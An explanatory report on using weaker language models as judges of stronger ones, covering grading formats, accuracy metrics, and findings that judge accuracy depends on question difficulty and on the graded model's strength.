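# When a Weaker Language Model Can Grade a Stronger One: Question Difficulty, Question Mix and Prompt Design

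## How one language model grades another, and what "weaker" means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer in free text, which is hard to grade. A script can check a multiple-choice letter against a key but can't assess whether an explanation is sound, and the people who can are slow and expensive. Developers and researchers therefore give much of this work to another language model, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The *judge* grades the answers of the *graded model*. Teams use the scores to compare models, decide on releases and supply rewards in training.

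The name and the standard set-up come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to maths. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to them. Where both named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models, so the much-quoted 85% describes a strong judge grading mostly weaker models, whereas many evaluations now use a weaker model to grade a stronger one.

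### A single grading call

A program inserts the question and the graded model's answer into a template of instructions, sends the text to the judge, and searches the reply for a verdict. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a judge as one model together with one prompt. One very short template in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) tells the judge that it is an expert grader, shows the problem and the response, and asks only for the probability that the final answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The 2023 prompt was longer. It listed qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and asked for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets.

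The brackets let a program find the verdict, but this step sometimes fails. Biskupski and Kleber tried four output formats on 37 models. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, used to measure its size) reliably put a verdict in brackets when asked, or included a small machine-readable record somewhere in the reply. Few could return only the record, and asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading commercial model of its day, left out closing brackets. Some evaluators avoid the problem. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter judge that must answer A, B or C, and the program reads the answer directly from the judge's next token (a word or piece of a word).

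A judge that reasons at length can also run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. In the evaluation of a Tamil language model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the judge had 8,000 tokens per call. On 21 long conversations it used all of them for reasoning and wrote no verdict, so the team had to regrade those conversations with three times as many tokens. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues count a missing verdict as half an acceptance. Counting it as a rejection would lower the score of any model whose answers take long to check.

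The same call can also return different verdicts. The Agaram team ran its judge four times on one file of 100 replies, using the setting meant to remove randomness, and the judge rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 replies usable. A lead of three or four points between two models means little when measured this way.

### One answer or two, with or without a solution

In *pointwise grading*, the judge sees one answer and scores it or marks it correct or incorrect. In *pairwise comparison*, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a list-wise form, in which the judge sees three or more answers at once.

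Pairwise comparison can detect differences too small to change a score on a ten-point scale, but it requires many comparisons. Twenty models make 190 pairs for every question, and careful evaluators run each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Comparing every model with a few fixed opponents reduces the number of pairs. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* uses a weak, a medium and a strong opponent. A win also doesn't show whether either answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats the win rate and a model's true accuracy as separate quantities that need separate estimates.

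The grading format can matter more than the choice of judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges' verdicts to predict how newer models would perform. Swapping one strong judge for another changed the squared prediction error by a median of 0.30, while switching between pairwise comparison and absolute scores changed it by a median of 0.78.

Either format can include a *reference answer*, a trusted solution shown to the judge alongside the answer it grades. Much of the judge's task is then to compare answers against the reference, rather than work out for itself what a right answer would look like. In a small early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 approved wrong maths answers in 14 of 20 gradings with the plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

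### Why the judge is often the weaker model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that automatic grading is most needed for newly released models, which are probably better than any available judge in at least some ways. The usual response is to choose judges from among the strongest recent models. The study of saturated benchmarks, for example, typically drew its judges from the three strongest models of the preceding six months.

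"Weaker" can also mean cheaper. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges whose list prices in April 2026 ran from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens, a 33-fold range. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skill in language teaching, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, at about $0.003 a task, and ranked Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model from the same family, first.

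A judge can also become the weaker model over time. Software teams often keep the same judge so that scores stay comparable from month to month, while the systems it grades improve. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied this situation using 20 pairs of successive coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks step by step) and found that judges more often accepted failed code when it came from a more capable agent.

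### Three meanings of "weaker"

People call a judge weaker when it has fewer parameters, has lower overall ability, or solves fewer of the questions in the test. A judge that is weaker in one of these senses is often weaker in the others, but not always.

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it grades. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that developers often prefer models trained further to judge because these do better at smaller sizes. Price is not a much better guide than size. In Norman and colleagues' data, gpt-oss 120B, at $0.15 per million tokens, judged objectively right and wrong answers more accurately than GPT-5.4 at $2.50, though the researchers had suppressed GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning for the test.

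Overall ability is more informative, but it hides large differences between kinds of question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes each pair of judge and graded model by their *solve rates*, the share of the test questions each answers correctly on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are neighbouring versions of one model, but on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the older solved 28.8% and the newer 60.5%, a gap of 31.7 percentage points. Qwen3.5-122B is much larger than Qwen3.5-35B, but on competitive programming problems the gap between them was only 8.5 points (73.7% against 65.2%).

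Solve rate matters most because a judge without a reference answer tends to compare the answer it is grading with the one it would have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this effect in its simplest form by using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Every judge understated the accuracy of models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. Judges tended to overstate the accuracy of less accurate models, which often shared their mistakes. In this report, a *weaker judge* is one that solves fewer of the test questions than the model it grades.

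Solving and grading are still different skills. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of prime factors, which are hard to find but trivial to multiply back together. A model can also misgrade a question it can solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sum about the price of some books, and it got the correct total of $280 when it solved the problem on its own. When it graded two wrong answers to the same question, it wrote out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295, the figure in one of the answers. A judge's solve rate is a good reason to trust or doubt it, but its verdicts need measuring too.

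### Measuring the verdicts

Suppose people check a model's answers to 100 questions and find that 90 are right. The table compares their verdicts with those of two hypothetical judges. One judge reads the answers and makes some mistakes, and the other accepts every answer.

| Measure | Meaning | Judge that reads | Judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | out of 90 | 81 | 90 |
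| Incorrect answers rejected | out of 10 | 7 | 0 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of correct answers accepted | 90% | 100% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | share of incorrect answers rejected | 70% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TPR and TNR | 80% | 50% |
| Agreement rate | share of all verdicts that match the truth | 88% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.47 | 0 |
| Reported score | share of all answers accepted | 84% | 100% |

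The useless judge, which marks every answer correct, has the best agreement rate. It matches the truth 90% of the time because the graded model is right 90% of the time, and its agreement rate rises with the graded model's accuracy.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a judge's labels with the researchers' on 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On one criterion, whether the response described its source faithfully, the labels agreed for 102 responses. But the judge had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Its balanced accuracy on that criterion was 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

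Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The judge that reads accepts 84 answers and rejects 16. If it assigned those verdicts at random, it would agree with the truth 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77.2% of the time. Kappa divides the judge's actual improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) = 0.47.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common wrong answers are, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy*. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, kappa is 0.60 when half of the graded model's answers are right, 0.47 when 90% are right and about 0.10 when 99% are right, while balanced accuracy stays at 80%. For tests of strong models, where wrong answers are rare, this is a good reason to report TPR and TNR separately and to use balanced accuracy as the summary.

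Agreement figures can also mislead when they leave out ties. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and attributed the gap to chance. Chance explains only part of it, because with three possible verdicts and a one-in-three chance of agreeing, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. Their agreement figure excludes ties, but their kappa apparently includes them. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.49.

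### Ranking models, scoring them and catching errors

How accurate a judge must be depends on its use. *Ranking* two models requires the least accuracy, provided the judge has the same TPR and TNR for both. Collot and colleagues show that the gap it reports is then the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. For the judge that reads, J is 0.6. It scores models that are right 90% and 80% of the time at 84% and 78%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order.

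This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If the judge has more trouble following the better model's solutions, and its TPR on them drops to 80%, that model's reported score falls to 75% and the ranking flips. Li observed one judge reverse a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a judge with a 90% agreement rate can be off by ten points in either direction for each model, so the agreement rate alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart.

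Typical results are better than that. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges could consistently rank models on maths problems. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), three judges ranked a set of models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 means the same order), though each judge had the true output as a reference. Such correlations make judges look better than they are, however. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a high correlation is easy to reach when the systems range widely from good to bad. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that judges' correlation with humans is low among models of similar ability, and a new model and its closest rival are usually similar. Li's coding judges reached rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, yet in eight cases they indicated an upgrade that tests of the code could not establish.

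*Estimating a score* requires that the judge's errors cancel out or have a known size. The judge that reads gives 84% to a model that deserves 90%. If it had rejected five correct answers and accepted five incorrect ones, it would have given 90% despite ten wrong verdicts. The three judges in *Qwen-AgentWorld* agreed on the order of the models but differed systematically in the scores they gave, so at most one judge's scores can be at the right level.

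*Picking out single wrong answers* is the most demanding job, because the judge's errors don't average out. The judge in the table rejects 16 answers, of which only seven are wrong, and accepts three wrong answers. Anyone who used it to clean a set of answers would throw away more correct answers than wrong ones. *From Calculation to Adjudication* advises against relying fully on individual verdicts, above all in law and health care. A weak judge is likely to fail at this job first. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), the number of correct answers accepted stayed fairly stable from the best judges to the worst, while the number of incorrect answers rejected fell quickly.

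## How question difficulty and the strength of both models affect a verdict

A weak judge usually recognises most correct answers, and its main error is accepting wrong ones. How often it does this depends on the question, the model that wrote the answer and the judge's ability. Most tests of judges don't separate these effects, but Zhou and colleagues did so in a large experiment published in September 2025.

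### Fifteen models in both roles

The researchers tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each one both as a judge and as a model being graded. The questions came from 12 existing tests and covered maths (2,347 questions, from school word problems to olympiads), college-level knowledge (1,196), and a mixture of logic, reading comprehension and graduate science (901). Every question had a known answer, which the judges didn't see.

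Each model answered each question 64 times. If pₘ(x) is the share of model m's answers to question x that were correct, and there are M models, the difficulty score is

d(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_M(x)) / M

The difficulty score is the average solve rate across varied models, so a high score means an easy question. Averaging prevents one model's weaknesses from determining which questions count as hard.

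The researchers drew eight answers for grading from each set of 64, four correct and four incorrect when the model had produced enough of both. Strong models make few mistakes on most questions, so an ordinary sample of their answers would contain too few incorrect ones to measure TNR, the share of incorrect answers a judge rejects. The judge read the question and one answer, wrote an explanation, and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

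### Why judges reject correct answers to hard questions

Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions into four equal groups by difficulty. The share of correct answers a judge accepts (TPR) rose steadily as questions got easier, in every subject and model family. The share of wrong answers it rejects (TNR) showed no clear trend.

The judges' written explanations suggest why. Judges often solve the question themselves, even when prompted only to look for mistakes, and then compare results. In one of the hardest maths questions (d = 0.075), Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the answer is 2/6, or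 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, also counted two favourable draws out of six, but then wrote that only one particular ball would work, arrived at 1/5 and rejected the answer.

To find out how common this is, the researchers took 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini read what GPT-4o had written about them. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. By this count, faulty solving is a large cause of false rejections but doesn't explain most of them. The count depends on GPT-4.1-mini's judgment, although it had the correct answer to work from.

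A simplified model shows why difficulty would affect TPR so much more than TNR. Suppose a judge does nothing except solve the question and accept any answer that matches its own. Let s be the judge's solve rate on the question. Let c be the chance that the judge and the graded model, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer. Then

TPR = s

TNR = 1 − (1 − s) × c

A harder question lowers s, and TPR falls by the same amount. TNR falls only to the extent that the two models' wrong answers match. If c is 0.1, a drop in s from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts TPR from 90% to 30% but TNR only from 99% to 93%. Real judges don't rely on matching alone, and their TPR also falls on harder questions, but by much less than this.

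The formula also explains why the judges' balanced accuracy fell below the 50% expected from random guessing on the hardest logic and reading questions. Many of these questions offer only three or four options. A judge that always chooses wrongly among three options never accepts a correct answer, so its TPR is zero. When the graded model is also wrong, the two choose the same wrong option half the time, so the judge's TNR is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 25%. The same judge would reach 44% with ten options and nearly 50% with open-ended answers. Zhou and colleagues saw no such dip in maths or in their ten-option knowledge questions.

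A low average solve rate can reflect an unusual convention or an error in the answer key, as well as real difficulty. One question asks whether "platypuses are reptiles" follows from a few premises, including that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth. The official answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile, but only 12% of the models' attempts gave that answer. When Qwen2.5-72B judged a correct answer, it found the reasoning mostly sound but rejected the answer because it considered "no" correct, as many people would.

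### Why strong models' mistakes are harder to catch

A judge's chance of catching a wrong answer depends heavily on which model wrote it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The researchers measured TNR only on questions that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, to keep the comparison fair. TPR was high in almost all cases and rose slightly, towards 100%, for the strongest graded models.

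Qwen3-32B solves more of the hard maths questions than Qwen2.5-72B does, so the 17% comes from a weaker judge grading a stronger model. Both models come from the same developer, and related models tend to share mistakes, which may have lowered the figure further. But TNR fell in the same way for nearly every judge in all three subject areas.

Weak models make visible mistakes. One problem was to find the probability that two people get an even sum if each picks a number at random from the first six primes. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and rejected the answer. A stronger model is more likely to leave out a case at the start and then reason correctly from the incomplete list. Each line follows from the one before, so a judge that checks line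 by line may find nothing wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on 98,782 incorrect answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check them for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The stronger the model that wrote the incorrect answers, the smaller the share with at least one of these flaws.

Matching answers alone could hardly produce a TNR of 17%. Under the formula above, the judge would have to get the question wrong and reach the same wrong answer as the graded model 83% of the time. More likely, the judge follows the solution it is grading and accepts it, as GPT-4 did when it copied a wrong total for the price of some books.

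The fall in TNR also affects how useful a judge is as a filter. On 181 fairly easy maths questions, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. When only the answers GPT-4o accepted were kept, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o had removed many of the smaller model's mistakes and fewer of the larger one's.

Two judges that reason at length before their verdict, versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, also caught fewer of the mistakes made by stronger models. Unlike the other judges, they had a higher TNR on easier questions. Both main trends also held for a judge with 235 billion parameters and under two other prompts, one of which included an instruction to solve the question first.

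All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and most of the questions have short answers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used harder material. They collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in maths, spent over 500 hours marking 200 solutions step by step. They marked a step wrong if it lacked justification or rested on an earlier mistake. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong.

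The researchers then gave the same task to 29 automatic judges. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. From the best general-purpose model to the worst, the share of wrong steps rejected (TNR) fell almost to zero while the share of correct steps accepted (TPR) rose almost to 100%, because the weak judges accepted nearly everything. The published averages imply that Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 each accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 10% and 14% of wrong ones, respectively.

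One solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open judges, accepted it without mentioning the gap. To catch an omission like this, a judge has to know what the proof should have included, because the missing part doesn't show up as a faulty line.

Here too, the weakest of the three graded models made the easiest mistakes to catch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 was largely unable to find the stronger models' errors.

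### When a better judge helps

Across all questions, judges with higher solve rates judged better, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looks quite different when the questions are sorted by difficulty. The table gives examples from Zhou and colleagues' maths questions.

| Average solve rate of the questions | Judges compared | Judges' own solve rates | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
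| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | about 40% and 60% | about 70% for both |
| 40–50% (medium) | a weaker model and Qwen3-32B | about 50% and 80% | about 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% (very easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | both near 100% | about 10 points apart |

On hard questions, judging ability rose with solving ability at first but soon levelled off. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable judging needs a fairly high solve rate, which none of their models reached on these questions. On very easy questions, nearly all the judges could find the answer, so they had similar solve rates, but they still differed in how well they caught mistakes.

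The link between a judge's solve rate and its balanced accuracy was closest on questions of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. The points followed a line closely, but the line was fairly flat. In the table, 30 extra points of solve rate go with about five extra points of balanced accuracy. If judges only matched answers, the gain would have been at least 15 points. A more capable judge is worth having on medium questions, but its grading is unlikely to improve as fast as its problem-solving.

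Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller and cheaper Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge accepted or rejected a graded model's answers, and the researchers measured how much higher the share of correct answers was among the accepted ones than among all of them. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy questions, on very hard ones, and whenever the graded model was strong, and Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well in these conditions.

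In the same conditions, however, neither judge helped much, raising the share of correct answers by about ten percentage points at most. Easy questions produce few wrong answers to remove, and both judges recognise the correct ones. On the hardest questions, neither can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. When the graded model is strong, both miss most of its mistakes. On the logic, reading and science questions, each judge rejected less than half of the strongest model's wrong answers, and the small judge rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

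A low TNR also makes differences between strong models harder to detect. With a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 17%, Youden's J is 0.12, so a ten-point lead appears as about one point, too small to distinguish from noise in a normal test. Checking whether a cheap judge agrees with an expensive one wouldn't reveal this problem, because both can make the same errors.

Anyone who wants to use these results has to know how hard the questions are, usually without an answer key or 15 models to try them on. Zhou and colleagues tested a cheaper measure. They had Qwen2.5-3B answer each question eight times and calculated how varied its answers were:

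difficulty = −(Σ qⱼ log qⱼ) / log 8

Here qⱼ is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer j. The measure is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all differ. If five attempts give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, it is 0.43. The trends for question difficulty and for the judge's ability reappeared with this measure. Its weakness is that a question looks easy if the small model makes the same mistake all eight times.

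A more direct method is to test the candidate judges on a labelled sample of questions. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B on half of the questions in a difficulty group, and the difference in balanced accuracy indicated which judge was worth paying for on the other half. On the hardest group, the difference was small and the cheaper Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as good. On the next-hardest group, the difference was large and GPT-4o's verdicts led to clearly better results.

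### Is checking easier than solving?

One argument for using weaker judges is that checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one incorrect, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between two models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a failure.

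With a plain prompt, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 50.9% of the pairs, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge that saw each pair in both answer orders and guessed each time would pass only about 25% of the time. Telling GPT-4o to write its own answer first raised its score to 56.6%.

The researchers also had the models solve the questions themselves. These are the shares of questions solved and of pairs judged correctly.

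| Model | Maths: solved / judged | Coding: solved / judged | All subjects: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 54.6% / 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 64.6% / 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 40.3% / 47.1% |

Overall, models judged answers about as well as they solved problems, and Tan and colleagues concluded that the two abilities are highly correlated. But judging was easier than solving in maths and much harder in coding, probably because a program can look right and still fail on a single unusual input. Even the maths result somewhat overstates the models' judging ability, since a judge had only two answers to choose from and a solver has to find one unaided.

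The choice of questions helps explain why the overall figures are so close. JudgeBench includes a question only if GPT-4o answered it correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. These questions are of medium difficulty for a model like GPT-4o, and Zhou and colleagues found the closest link between solving and judging at that level.

Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the first set, built from GPT-4o's answers, to 44.8% on the second, because the second set consisted of questions that Claude itself answered inconsistently. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly less than the 56.6% it scored on its own pairs. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger model's wrong answers are harder to tell from its right ones, which fits the fall in TNR that Zhou and colleagues measured.

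JudgeBench's early scores are out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, had reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting and 70.6% at its lowest. At the highest setting, it judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues conclude that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they check, and their results seem to support this more hopeful view. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each check its own olympiad solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right.

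A judge can match the solver in this comparison without checking anything. Its score is the share of steps it marks correctly, so if it accepts every step, its score equals the solver's solve rate. It scores higher than the solver if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps, which alone would have brought its score close to its own solve rate.

Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on whole solutions are better evidence. It produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72, yet when it judged whether each of the 200 solutions was fully correct, its balanced accuracy was 78.2%. The published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected about 59% of the flawed ones. So a model can often tell that a proof has gone wrong without being able to write a complete proof itself. But the result gives little reason to trust it on GPT-5's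 proofs, because 68 of the flawed solutions were Claude Sonnet 4's own, and those had the easiest errors to catch. It also didn't have to find the right error, since rejecting any step was enough to reject the solution.

Pandit and colleagues' ranking of all the judges also points the other way, since it roughly followed the models' ability to solve very difficult maths problems. The researchers suggest that a judge may need some basic solving ability before it can check such work at all. That fits Zhou and colleagues' results on hard questions, where judges did poorly and small improvements in solving ability didn't help. Checking may be easier than solving for a judge that can nearly solve the problem, but close to impossible for one that is far from solving it.

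Judges grade much better when they have more time to reason. In Hard2Verify, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. (The score is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which is low if either is low.) Giving gpt-oss-20B up to 16 quick attempts and taking the majority verdict barely helped. Pandit and colleagues explain that each step of a proof depends on the ones before, so a judge gains more from one careful reading than from many quick ones.

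Asking for a verdict on every step, rather than directly for the first wrong step, also helped some judges find the first error in a solution. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same measure from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. The more capable judges tended to benefit, and the researchers recommend trying both prompts on each judge.

Training can also make a model a much better judge. On JudgeBench, a model built from Llama-3.1-8B and trained to score answers chose correctly 62.3% of the time, against 40.9% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The difference overstates the benefit, because the trained model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict. Still, the trained model did better than the ordinary Llama-3.1-405B, which is about 50 times its size and chose correctly 56.9% of the time.

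Checking an answer can take fewer tokens than solving the problem, even where it isn't easier. On the same 181 maths questions as before, GPT-4o alone solved 95.2%. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers and GPT-4o filtered them, accuracy was 95.4%, and GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per answer instead of 482. This reduction came from a strong judge checking a weaker model, though, and Qwen3-4B alone was already right 93.8% of the time.

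### Judging research proposals

Many of the things people would like models to judge lack the verifiable answers that maths and coding questions have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

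Before discussion, even the experts agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Anthropic explains in a summary of the work that the test concentrates on cases where people agree because human judgment is the only ground truth available for such tasks. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. On these pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with the label 77% of the time.

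Of the 19 models tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate, at 60%. The others' results were statistically no different from chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing can score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, and the best of 19 guessers could well score about 60%. Fable 5's result is probably more than luck, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer. Its accuracy also rose with longer reasoning when it scored the proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

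Baig and colleagues found that models newer than Fable 5 were no better at judging research proposals. Opus 5 and Kimi K3, two of the latest releases in the test, both scored within the range expected from chance. On maths questions, by contrast, a newer model that solves more can be expected to judge better, at least at medium difficulty.

When two proposals were written in response to the same question, the models gave great weight to how well each one answered it, which explains part of their failure. The scoring instructions, given to both the models and the human researchers, said not to dwell on this. Accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points when the models were not shown the question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

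A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores and change some of the labels, since the labels are quick impressions from people who often disagreed.

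Models do much better at carrying out research than at judging plans for it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score, though this estimate is rough and the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Unlike a judge of proposals, which never sees experimental results, a model in this test can abandon a poor idea after one failed experiment.

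## Why judges favour stronger and similar models, and whether panels help

Weak judges catch fewer of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's. In a pairwise comparison, a weak judge may therefore prefer a strong model's wrong answer to a weak model's right one. Judges may also favour their own answers, or those of models with similar training. Evaluators often try to solve both problems by using a panel of judges, but a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes.

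### When the weaker model has the right answer

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan and colleagues tested how judges compare two answers to a maths question. Eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and served as judges. The questions were 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K), 254 multiple-choice problems (AQUA-RAT) and 1,516 hard competition problems (MATH). Pairing the models, including each with itself, gave 36 combinations. The judge saw each pair of worked answers in both orders and had to decide whether both were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was.

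When exactly one answer was correct, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the correct one. The table gives examples for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the best judges, with the models' solve rates on the same questions in brackets.

| Model with the right answer | Model with the wrong answer | Questions | Correct verdicts | Number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (64.5%) | Gemma 2 2B (7.1%) | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
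| Qwen 2.5 72B (83.7%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (75.4%) | AQUA-RAT | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (75.4%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (82.5%) | AQUA-RAT | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B (37.5%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (93.5%) | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B (7.1%) | Llama 3.1 70B (47.1%) | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |

Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards better models, even when those models are wrong. The pattern is strong, but it has other possible explanations. The lowest scores come from very few questions, and these are unusual. If a model that solves 93.5% of school problems gets one wrong and a model that solves 37.5% gets it right, the question may contain a trap, the answer key may be faulty, or the small model may have reached the right number by luck. A judge that ignored the writing and solved the problem itself would probably fail on many of these questions too. The judge may also have often accepted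 both answers rather than picking the wrong one, since about half of all verdicts were "both correct".

The researchers suspected that judges respond to a confident, competent style. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of four large judges from the answers' vocabulary, or from sequences of parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, which contain almost no mathematical content. The classifiers correctly predicted 69% to 76% of the verdicts. Always guessing "both correct" would have been right 50% to 55% of the time, so surface features add about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may not come from style, because vocabulary also reveals the type of question. For example, an answer about shopping probably belongs to an easy word problem, which both models probably solved.

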